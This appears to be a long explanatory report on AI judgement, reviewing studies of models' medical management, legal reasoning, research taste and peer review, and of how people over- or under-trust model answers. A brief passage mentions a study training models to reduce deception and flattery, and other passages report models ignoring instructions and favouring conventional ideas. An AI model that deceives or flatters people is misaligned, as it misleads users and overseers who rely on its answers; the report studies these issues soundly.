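Even a perfect diagnosis doesn't determine what to do, because tests and treatments can do harm and patients differ in which harms they most want to avoid. Doctors call deciding what to do "management".

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 15% chance that a patient has a blood clot. Blood thinners would help if she has one, but they can cause serious bleeding. Let p be the chance of a clot, B the benefit of treating someone who has one, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile if

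p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (B + H)

If the patient rates the benefit at 9 and the harm at 1, she should accept treatment whenever the chance of a clot is above 10%. A second patient with the same symptoms also rates the benefit at 9, but she fears bleeding more and rates the harm at 3, so her threshold is 3/12, or 25%. If both have a 15% chance of a clot, the first should accept treatment and the second should decline, even though their records are identical. A model could estimate that chance perfectly and still recommend the wrong treatment because it didn't find out how much the patient feared bleeding.

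A randomised trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested management with written cases. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 practising doctors answered questions about what to do next in five cases, either with GPT-4 and their usual resources or with their usual resources alone. The graders used checklists that experts had agreed on. Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same cases to o1-preview. They did the same with six diagnostic cases from an earlier study of 50 generalist doctors. These are the median scores:

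| | Diagnosis | Management |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% | 34% |

On diagnosis, o1-preview's lead over the doctors was not statistically significant, because there were only six cases. On management, its lead was very large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But the doctors' management scores, at about a third of the marks, probably understate how well they handle cases. They may have left out steps that seemed too obvious to mention, while a model tends to write down everything. The doctors' scores also came from the earlier trial, so nobody graded the two sets of answers side by side without knowing which were o1-preview's.

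The doctors were qualified but had not written the checklist, and they scored far lower. This also strengthens the suspicion that EuroExec's business experts did so well partly because they had written the checklists themselves.

No one carried out the proposed treatment in either medical study. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency department decisions are often about urgency, immediate treatment and where to send the patient, rather than the exact diagnosis. Their emergency experiment did not test any of those three decisions.

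### Why a good model may not help its user

In the same table, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the diagnostic cases, but doctors who could use it scored only 76%, about the same as doctors who couldn't.

One explanation is that doctors cannot tell when the model is right and they are wrong. Suppose a doctor would diagnose 70 of 100 patients correctly and a model 90. Both are right about 65, only the doctor is right about 5, only the model is right about 25, and both are wrong about the other 5. If the doctor keeps her own opinion in four out of five disagreements, regardless of who is right, she will be right about 65 + 4 + 5 = 74 patients, only four more than without the model. She would be right about 90 if she always accepted the model's answer, and about 95 if she always knew which of them to believe. But knowing which to believe takes much of the judgement she needed help with.

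On the management cases, doctors with GPT-4 scored almost the same as GPT-4 alone. Xing suggests that they may have deferred to it without thinking for themselves. They may also have used it sensibly, as a reminder of points they had forgotten, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. GPT-4 was not much better than the doctors in that trial, which limited how much it could help them. A doctor willing to change her mind could have gained far more from o1-preview on these cases.

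Patients face a further difficulty, because they have to supply the facts themselves. High scores on written cases depend partly on whoever wrote the cases and chose which facts to include. Suppose the bakery owner wakes with chest pain and asks a chatbot for advice. She mentions lifting sacks of flour but not the long flight she took home last week, because she sees no connection. The model suggests a strained muscle. A doctor writing up the case would have included the flight, since it raises the chance of a clot in the lungs, and the same model might then have told her to go to hospital.

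A model can make up for some of this by asking good questions, which is the skill Microsoft's test measures. But in that test the second model answers every question clearly and in medical language, whereas a frightened patient may misunderstand the question or forget to mention the flight. Microsoft announced a trial in Boston in which patients will use the system directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of independent doctors. This would test whether the system can get the facts from real people. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that producing a good list of diagnoses is different from improving care. To show an improvement, researchers would have to follow the patients and count the harms, delays and unnecessary tests.

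### A car accident and two kinds of law

Laws can be written as rules or standards. Suppose a customer slips on spilt milk in the bakery. A rule might make the owner liable if she left the spill for more than five minutes. Anyone with a clock can apply that, but she would be liable even if she took six minutes because she was helping somebody who had fainted. A standard would make her liable if she failed to take reasonable care. A judge could then excuse the delay, but two judges may disagree about what was reasonable.

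In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested how GPT-4o handles the tension between strict law and sympathy by giving it a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Other researchers had run the same experiment on 31 US federal judges. The experienced judges considered matters outside the law, while law students followed precedent closely. GPT-4o behaved like the students, and which side seemed more sympathetic did not affect its decisions. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* calls the students' approach "formalist" and the judges' approach "realist".

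The same two researchers then tested GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* with an everyday question about which state's law should apply to a car accident. Suppose two drivers from one state collide in another, and only one of the two states limits how much an injured person can claim. Under a traditional rule, the court applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Under a common modern standard, it applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, so the judge must weigh where the accident happened against where the drivers live.

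According to the Czech magazine Computertrends, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of cases, while 61 federal judges did so in 52%. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Among older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, o4-mini 79% and GPT-4.1 50%.

The judges' score is surprisingly low, since guessing between two states would be right about half the time. The researchers still do not conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. They argue that this apparent weakness in human judges is a strength, because people can depart from the law when following it would lead to a bad result. A standard deliberately gives judges some discretion. A researcher who marks one answer as correct under a standard has already decided how to use that discretion, so a judge who disagrees will lose points.

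The experiment offers little support for this defence of the judges, though it is plausible. If the judges had been departing from the law to be fair, we might expect them to have favoured the more sympathetic party, but they did not. They may have had some other idea of fairness, but they also made mistakes under the rule, where they had much less discretion. They did somewhat better under the rule than under the standard, though that difference could be due to chance. Some of the gap between GPT-5 and the judges is therefore probably due to the judges' mistakes.

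GPT-5's consistency would be an advantage in routine disputes under a clear rule, because two people with the same accident ought to get the same result. It is less reassuring in cases that lawmakers didn't foresee. To test whether a model can recognise such cases, researchers would need examples in which lawyers broadly agree that following the letter of the law would be wrong. They would also need similar examples in which following it would be right, to catch models that depart from it too easily.

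### What ordinary people find reasonable

Legal standards often depend on what a reasonable person would do, so one can test a model by comparing its answers with people's. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) used 25 questions, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They asked about half of 500 people for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount. They also asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 for the reasonable amount, putting each question to each model 20 times.

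The models' answers usually fell within the range of people's answers, but the overall pattern differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions. The models agreed with each other much more than people did. On the landlord question, nearly all the models answered 24 hours, as if the standard were a rule.

Too much agreement matters if a model is used in place of a jury. Suppose 30% of people think that 24 hours is too little notice. The chance that a jury of 12 random people includes none of them is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%, so the other jurors will almost always hear the objection. It would never come up among twelve copies of a model that always answers 24 hours.

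Some of the typical answers also differed a good deal:

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

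Patel and colleagues see signs here that the models favour governments and companies. They also write that no typical answer from the models was "wildly divergent" from people's, which is hard to reconcile with the gap between 90 days and 10.

The models may have known more law. US immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone who has been ordered to leave, and many states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. A model that recalls these figures will seem to side with the government on the first question and to be rigid on the second. Legal knowledge can't explain every difference, since no law sets the share of profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features. The researchers did not design their questions to detect political leanings, and they call these findings preliminary.

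They also found that the models' answers were closer to those of people who were white, male, older or more educated. The differences were small. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of answers, the models scored 0.702 with men and 0.695 with women, and 0.702 with white people and 0.686 with others. The researchers calculated statistical significance from thousands of simulated pairings of the same few hundred people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

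The researchers told the models to answer without reasoning and gave them no facts about any particular case, whereas a juror would hear evidence about the flat, the tenant and the repair. The study therefore measures first impressions. A model that reasons about a full case might rely less on a familiar number.

Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) used fuller scenarios and more than 10,000 simulated judgements. Models judging whether somebody had been careless gave more weight to what people normally do than to costs and benefits, as ordinary people do. They also rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair, which was closer to consumers' views than to lawyers'. They were better at identifying what matters to people than at judging how much it matters. With fuller scenarios, models can follow ordinary people's reasoning even where it departs from legal doctrine.

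### Who decides what is correct

Whether a diagnosis is right depends on which disease the patient has, though doctors sometimes record the wrong one. More tests or a longer follow-up can correct the record. As in forecasting, an evaluation can therefore show that a model is better than every available expert, if it is.

The right treatment depends partly on what the patient wants. Doctors can establish how often a drug causes bleeding, but only the patient can decide how much of that risk to accept. A checklist written by 25 experts can't include her decision, so a model that scores 89% on it may identify what doctors would consider without identifying what she should choose.

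In law, the correct answer depends on which question the court is settling. If the court has to apply the 90-day limit, the models' answer about detention is right and the public's is wrong. If a jury has to decide what the community considers reasonable, the public's answer counts, and a model that gives the legal figure answers the wrong question. Even a model that matched the public perfectly would be a poor guide to a law that protects an unpopular minority.

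Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that a model could predict a good judge's decision accurately and still be an undesirable judge, because its prediction would come from correlations in legal texts. This is a serious objection if the model is to decide the case, since the loser deserves a reason that actually led to the decision. It matters much less to someone who only wants to know how a court is likely to rule. If the customer who slipped on the milk offers to settle for £5,000, the bakery owner needs an accurate estimate of what a judge would award, however the model arrives at it.

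## Can language models tell good research from bad?

Unlike doctors and judges, who decide cases that other people bring to them, researchers also have to choose which problems to work on, usually long before anyone knows what will come of the work. Research taste is the ability to tell in advance which questions and plans are worth pursuing.

Language models are now very good at finding errors in finished papers. They have done much worse at choosing between proposed projects, though the tests of this skill are small and their measures of a good choice are doubtful. AI companies are particularly interested in this skill because they want models to do more of the research on AI.

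### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, tested whether models prefer the same projects as people who do AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. They built the test in five steps:

1. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, which runs four-month projects. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from each proposal to a question that might have prompted it. The team added some questions of its own, removed weak ones and ended up with 45.
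2. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question. A series of filters, most of them run by the same model, kept three per question, or 135 in all.
3. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher). Four of them scored each proposal and said how confident they were.
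4. The four then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and each researcher revised their own scores.
5. The team kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had strong confidence about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the right answer. No proposal could appear more than ten times, which left 92 pairs.

For the human baseline, Baig and colleagues compared these answers with the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the answer. The scores matched the answers on 77% of pairs. Of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5 got 60%, Kimi K3 got 59% and the worst got 41%. The models' average was 52%, barely better than guessing. Newer models were not reliably better. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56%, while Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, scored 51%.

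Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance. Even that may overstate its ability, because it was the best of 19. A single guesser would have roughly a 4% chance of scoring about 60% or more, but with 19 independent guessers, the chance that at least one would do so is about half.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's score was not just luck. It rose from 48% to 60% as the researchers increased the model's reasoning effort, which controls how long it works on an answer. When the model scored one proposal at a time, its score also rose with effort, from 46% to 58%. No other model improved with effort in both tests. But both tests used the same pairs of proposals, so together they are weaker evidence than two tests on different pairs would be.

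### Distracted by the question

The models had particular trouble when both proposals answered the same question. These are the shares of pairs that some of them got right:

| | All pairs | Different questions | Same question | Same question, hidden from the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | 77% | 76% | 82% | – |
| Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
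| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |

Researchers and models were both told to judge each proposal on its merits, not on how well it answered the question, but the models often ignored this instruction. On pairs that shared a question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% on the other pairs. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points, though with only 18 such pairs, this is a gain of about three pairs per model. Still, the failure seems to come more from the models' focus on the question than from an inability to judge research, and a user can avoid it by leaving the question out.

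Reversing the order of the proposals also changed the probability that Qwen3.7-Max gave, by an average of 25 points. Some of that was noise, because asking again in the same order changed it by 16 points. Fable 5's probability changed by about 4 points in both cases. Models whose answers changed less when the order was reversed tended to be more accurate.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, which was more important and which was easier to complete. The models' judgements of novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. The models tended to prefer the proposals they judged more important, and those judgements had little relation to the researchers' preferences. So the models could recognise novelty but gave it less weight than the researchers did.

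### What agreement with researchers can prove

The figure of 77% depends on heavy selection. When the researchers first scored the proposals alone, they agreed on 53% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%. It rose only where a researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and the rule about two-point gaps raised it further. TASTE therefore covers the few comparisons on which these researchers came close to a shared view, and there was hardly any consensus on the rest for a model to match.

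When the team summarised *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the people had discussed their scores and the models had not. The team defended the comparison, arguing that a good reasoning model can think for longer instead of discussing, but accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. Another reader estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models couldn't search the web.

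The answers also came mostly from two of the ten researchers, who supplied 65 of the 92, while four supplied none. A model with good taste could therefore lose points for disagreeing with those two. The human baseline came from a more even mix of colleagues, which makes this less worrying.

The second step creates a less obvious problem, because Opus 4.6 threw out the proposals it had written but rated lowest. If other models rate proposals similarly, they would have rejected the same ones, and those that remain would all look good to them. Models may therefore be better at rejecting bad ideas than their scores suggest. The Kickstarter projects were not filtered this way, which may be one reason models did so much better on them.

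Researchers can also agree without being right. If each researcher independently picks the better proposal 87% of the time, two of them will agree on 0.87² + 0.13², or 77%, of pairs. But they could also agree that often because they share a preference for a certain kind of project. Nobody carried out the projects, so we can't tell which explanation is correct.

An informal trial gives some idea of how noisy real selection is. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, which they had picked from 40, in a meeting to choose projects for the Fellows Program, without telling the selectors. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last.

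Other researchers have tried measures that don't depend on asking people which project they prefer. *TastyBench* tested whether models could tell which papers would gain citations faster. The models were quite bad at it, but the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and labelled them with the reviewers' scores for soundness. That is a much larger set than TASTE, but a sound project may still not be worth doing.

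### Reviewing finished papers

Models look far better at judging finished work. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard run a service that pays academics to review draft papers before journal submission. They took 134 of these reviews, covering 124 papers, and had Claude Opus review the same papers. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews of each paper and rated the AI review better every time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*.

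People judged only a small part of this comparison. Three former journal editors compared ten randomly selected pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of cases, which is 26 of 30 judgements if each editor judged all ten. The result is striking because the service pays its reviewers well and editors have praised their work, but it covers only ten papers. The AI judge's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the AI grader in the EuroExec business test also exaggerated the differences between answers.

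The editors' preference doesn't show that the criticisms were correct or that the papers improved. A review that covers every part of a paper in clear prose may please an editor more than a short one that finds the single fatal flaw. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, calls the study substantial and interesting but says it doesn't support its headline claims. He also gave the study to Claude Opus 5.5 with King and Worthington's own prompt, and the model recommended major revisions.

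Planted errors give a firmer test because there is a right answer. In a 2008 study, researchers added mistakes, such as a faulty method of assigning patients at random, to papers about medical trials. The 607 reviewers, who were not told about the mistakes, read up to three papers each. They found 27% of the errors. A team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California has since given the same papers to 15 models. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors and the weakest model found more than half, according to *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* on the Polish site GeekWeek. The models might have read about the 2008 study in training, but the best result on 58 trials published in 2026 was 99%.

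The gap between models and human reviewers is partly due to how they were compared. Nobody had asked the reviewers for a full list of errors, and a reviewer who finds one good reason to reject a paper may sensibly stop there. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison a little unfair because a model won't stop looking. The share of errors found also doesn't account for false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to every sentence would score 100%. Despite these caveats, an author would be foolish not to have a model check a paper for mistakes.

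James Zou, interviewed in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*, values AI for finding errors and gaps but considers it limited in judging the relative significance of research. King and Worthington themselves worry that AI reviews favour conventional ideas. A journal that used one model to review every paper would apply the same preferences to all of them.

### Six days on an unanswered question

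Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether a model could run a whole research project. They found two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was trained on.

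The researchers gave each paper's main question to Claude Opus 4.8, in a scaffold that let it run experiments and use the web. It had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and more money for computing. The answers were not online, so it could not look them up. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference paper, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave the results for one paper a 2 and those for the other a 1.

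The model could do the engineering with almost no help. It fixed broken software, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce its results. Its survey of earlier work impressed both authors who graded the papers, and its first hypotheses resembled theirs. It was also honest enough to drop attractive claims when its tests didn't support them.

But it gave up on its ideas far too easily. It tried its most ambitious idea first, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, then moved on to something less ambitious, so it tended to end up with its weakest idea. In the personas project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, it concluded after a few failed attempts that no method of that kind could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

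Feedback from AI reviewers did not fix either paper. The model could send drafts to several reviewers, including a copy of itself that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The model responded by adding caveats when it needed a new approach, partly because the reviews listed the fatal flaws among many trivial ones. It also gave too much weight to one outside AI reviewer that recommended accepting early drafts.

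Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To find out whether models are better at judging research than at doing it, Kirgis and colleagues would need to include some good papers.

The graders knew that a model had written the papers, and they may have favoured the methods they had chosen. Anonymous review would have removed this bias but made the verdicts depend much more on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Two papers are also a very small sample. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or scaffold caused them. Both models date from mid-2026, and stronger ones have since appeared.

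### Where researchers took a wrong turn

Wenbo's *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes how Anthropic compared its models' research choices with those of its researchers. The company picked out moments when a researcher working with Claude took a wrong turn. It showed a model everything in the session up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the project turned out, then judged whether the researcher's next step or the model's was better. Opus 4.7 won 50% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos won 60%.

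The test includes only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so a score of 50% doesn't support Wenbo's conclusion that researchers' taste is no longer better than the model's. Suppose a researcher makes 100 choices and 20 are mistakes. A model that improves on 12 of the 20 scores 60%. If it would also have made worse choices in 30 of the 80 cases where the researcher chose well, the project would go much worse with the model choosing. A score of 50% is also unimpressive in itself, because it means the model does better than a known mistake only half the time.

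The result is more encouraging if models are used only when a researcher is already stuck, since the researcher can ask for another direction and ignore it if it looks no better. The rise from 50% to 60% is more informative than either figure alone, provided the models were tested on the same moments. But the judge came from the same family as the models, so it may have shared some of their preferences.

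### Flaws, results and choices

Criticising a paper, predicting a result and choosing a project require different judgements. Suppose a laboratory can fund only one of two projects. The first improves an existing tool, has an 80% chance of working and would save other researchers 10 weeks of work if it works. The second tests a new idea, has a 10% chance of working and would save them 200 weeks if it works. A good critic will find more weaknesses in the second plan, and a good forecaster will say that it will probably fail. Both are right, but the second project is the better choice if the laboratory cares about the average outcome, because it saves 20 weeks on average and the first saves 8.

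Predicting an experiment's result is the easiest of the three to score, because the answer is known once the experiment is done. It is a kind of causal forecast, like those in the Freeciv tests, but results from a computer game are weak evidence of how well current models predict real experiments.

Researchers can also use experimental results to score the ideas themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and flattery, and then measured whether the methods worked. The best methods significantly reduced the behaviour they targeted, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, the researchers gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours each to develop methods.

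When tests are this quick, though, a system needs less taste, because it can try many training methods and keep whichever scores highest instead of predicting which is best. If each trial takes a year, someone has to choose which methods to try before seeing how they perform.

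## Do people overrate or underrate the judgement of language models?

People do both. In experiments, they accept a model's individual answers too readily, especially when it explains them at length, but in surveys, few say they would let AI make important decisions alone. The evidence that people overrate models is much stronger than the evidence that they underrate them, but most of it comes from questions of fact rather than judgement.

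People may overrate a model's judgement because they believe it is objective, since it was trained on more text than anyone could read and has nothing to gain. But an adviser with no stake in the answer can still be biased. A model earns nothing from the bakery owner's second shop, yet its advice may change if she lists her options in a different order. People may underrate a model's judgement because they believe machines will always lack judgement, which is harder to maintain now that AI systems forecast nearly as well as the best people. The same person can hold both beliefs, distrusting AI in general while trusting the particular answer it gives them.

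### What people tell pollsters

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on hiring, loans, college admission or parole.

This measures what people would allow AI to do, not how good they think it is. Someone might believe that a model predicts reoffending better than a parole board and still want a person to answer for the decision. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* comes closer to measuring what people think of AI's ability. It reports that 43% of Americans, the largest group, think AI cannot reason better than humans. But someone could give that answer and still believe that AI reasons as well as people do, or that it will overtake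 them in a few years.

Other surveys ask about people's hopes and fears for AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). It found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, while 31% expected AI to affect them personally for the worse over the next 20 years and 23% for the better. The sample is large enough to make these figures reliable, but they don't measure what people think of AI's judgement. People may fear AI because they think it makes bad decisions, or because they think it makes decisions well enough to take their jobs.

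Expert surveys are mostly about when AI will reach some level of ability, rather than which decisions it can make well now. To find out whether people overrate a model, researchers have to compare how well people think it performs a task with how well it actually does.

### Wrong answers about films

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how people respond when a model offers answers that are nearly always wrong. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone was asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. They picked details that people rarely write about, because a model trained mostly on text would probably invent an answer. They used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which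 got almost all of the questions wrong.

In each experiment, some people had access to the AI's answers and others did not. These are the shares of questions on which people said "I don't know", left a blank or typed something meaningless, when no money was at stake:

| Experiment | People | How the AI's answers appeared | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | 314 | On request, from the live model | 36% | 6% |
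| 1b | 310 | On request, recorded earlier | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | On request, recorded earlier | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | 843 | On request, recorded earlier | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | 853 | Automatically, recorded earlier | 35% | 1% |

People in Experiment 2 also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI, their average confidence was 30 and they got 28% of the questions right. With AI, their average confidence was 76 and they got 10% right, so some people must have accepted the model's wrong answers in place of correct ones they already had or could have worked out.

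In experiments 2 to 4, the researchers also offered some people 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Answering "I don't know" cost nothing. In experiment 2, people with money at stake asked the AI about slightly fewer questions (4.9 of the six instead of 5.4) and got 17% right instead of 10%, but they still hardly ever declined to answer. On these figures, the average person lost about 8 cents over the six questions without AI and about 38 cents with it. In experiment 3, reminding people of the stakes before every question raised the share of "I don't know" answers among those with AI from 2% to 8%.

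Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot have been sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has a good reason to prefer its answer to a hunch. When the researchers tried the questions on three more advanced models, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right about the rest. The experiments therefore show that people failed to notice a kind of question on which the model was unreliable, not that they overrate models in general. Nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers to the same degree.

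The results should still worry anyone who relies on human supervision to catch a model's mistakes. The people in these experiments had the final say on every answer, as most Americans seem to want, but this helped them little. A manager who approves a model's hiring decisions may be in a similar position, except that nobody will ever show her the right answers.

### Fluent explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether users can tell a doubtful answer from a solid one. The study involved 301 people and three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o-mini). People read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.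 Users don't normally see these probabilities.

In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right answer only 59–60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. So the models' internal numbers contained a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the readers.

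Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Trusting a longer explanation more is an understandable mistake. When an accountant explains a recommendation in detail, the detail is some evidence that she has studied the accounts, because inventing it would take effort. But a language model can write an equally detailed explanation for a wrong answer in seconds.

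The wording of an answer helped people more than its length did. People were less confident when an answer began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that matched such phrases to the model's own confidence, by keeping only the responses in which the two happened to match. In those responses, people were better at judging which answers were right. They still didn't choose more right answers themselves, because most knew too little about the subject to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A warning is more useful to someone who can look for the answer elsewhere or put off the decision.

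The study also found that people overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but this finding is less convincing. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only about half the time. A reader who expected the models' usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't as easily explain why readers were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

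Showing users a model's stated confidence would not solve the problem either. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) reports that current models are still overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. If this also holds for open decisions, a model's stated confidence will be least reliable on the hard ones, where users most need it.

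### From mathematics to wisdom

People rarely test a model on the decision they care about, and instead guess from how it does on other tasks. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people learn most from a model's failures on tasks that people find easy and its successes on tasks that people find hard. People therefore think a model that solves a difficult mathematics problem is probably wise about business, and doubt that one that miscounts the letters in a word is good at anything.

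Both inferences would be reasonable about a person, since someone who can do advanced mathematics can almost certainly count letters, but they are less safe about a model. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, in unfamiliar patterns. Yet *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

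A model's success on hard problems is some evidence that it has good judgement. Models that did well on very hard expert questions tended to do better in the Kickstarter tournament, though newer models were not reliably better at choosing between research proposals.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these inferences by asking people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showing them its answer to a different question, and letting them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate.

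When people did change their confidence in a model, they could be badly mistaken. People who saw a correct answer about the philosopher David Hume's theory of morality became more confident that the model could tell whether it is worse to stab someone in the heart or to take away a son's games for skipping school. Meta's Llama 2 got the Hume question right and the stabbing question wrong.

Such mistakes can make a better model less useful, as in this example adapted from the paper. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Its user knows this, so he gives it 100 arithmetic problems and gets 100 right answers. Another model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus, but not basic calculus. Its user sees it do advanced calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it 100 problems of each of the three kinds. She gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If each right answer earns a user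 £1 and each wrong one costs £2, the first user gains £100 and the second gains nothing.

Vafa and colleagues examined whether this happens with eight real models, all now out of date. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers mattered equally, and worst when mistakes mattered much more than right answers. The second result is weak evidence, because all eight scores in that case were between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also estimated people's expectations with a small language model trained on the survey, instead of asking people about each of the eight models.

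People also see a biased sample of AI outputs. *The 99th Percentile Illusion in AI*, a post on LessWrong, argues that media and users share the most astonishing outputs, so the public bases its expectations on AI's best performance instead of its usual performance. The post doesn't measure this effect, and the same process could also spread the most ridiculous failures.

### Old failures and ignored advice

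Early failures can leave people with too low an opinion of a system. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) summarises research in which people tended to overestimate AI, but underestimated it if their first experiences exposed its weaknesses. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2015 experiment in which people were especially reluctant to use a forecasting algorithm after watching it perform, even when they saw it beat a human forecaster.

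It is often reasonable to learn more from a model's mistakes than from its successes, because a wrong answer to a question you expected it to get right is more informative than a correct one. People go wrong when they apply the lesson to a different model. Someone who tried GPT-4 on forecasting questions in 2023 and decided that it was no better than a coin flip was about right, but would be badly wrong to think the same of the best systems in 2026. That opinion may also last a long time, because a person who has given up on AI forecasts won't see them improve. It is unclear how many people make this mistake, since these experiments tested reactions to particular systems and not to their successors.

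People also discount good advice for reasons that have little to do with AI. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, although moving further would have made them more accurate. If the bakery owner expected sales of £120,000 and a well-informed adviser said £150,000, she would typically settle on about £130,000. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, reports two experiments with 89 people, who also made less use of advice from artificial advisers than they could have.

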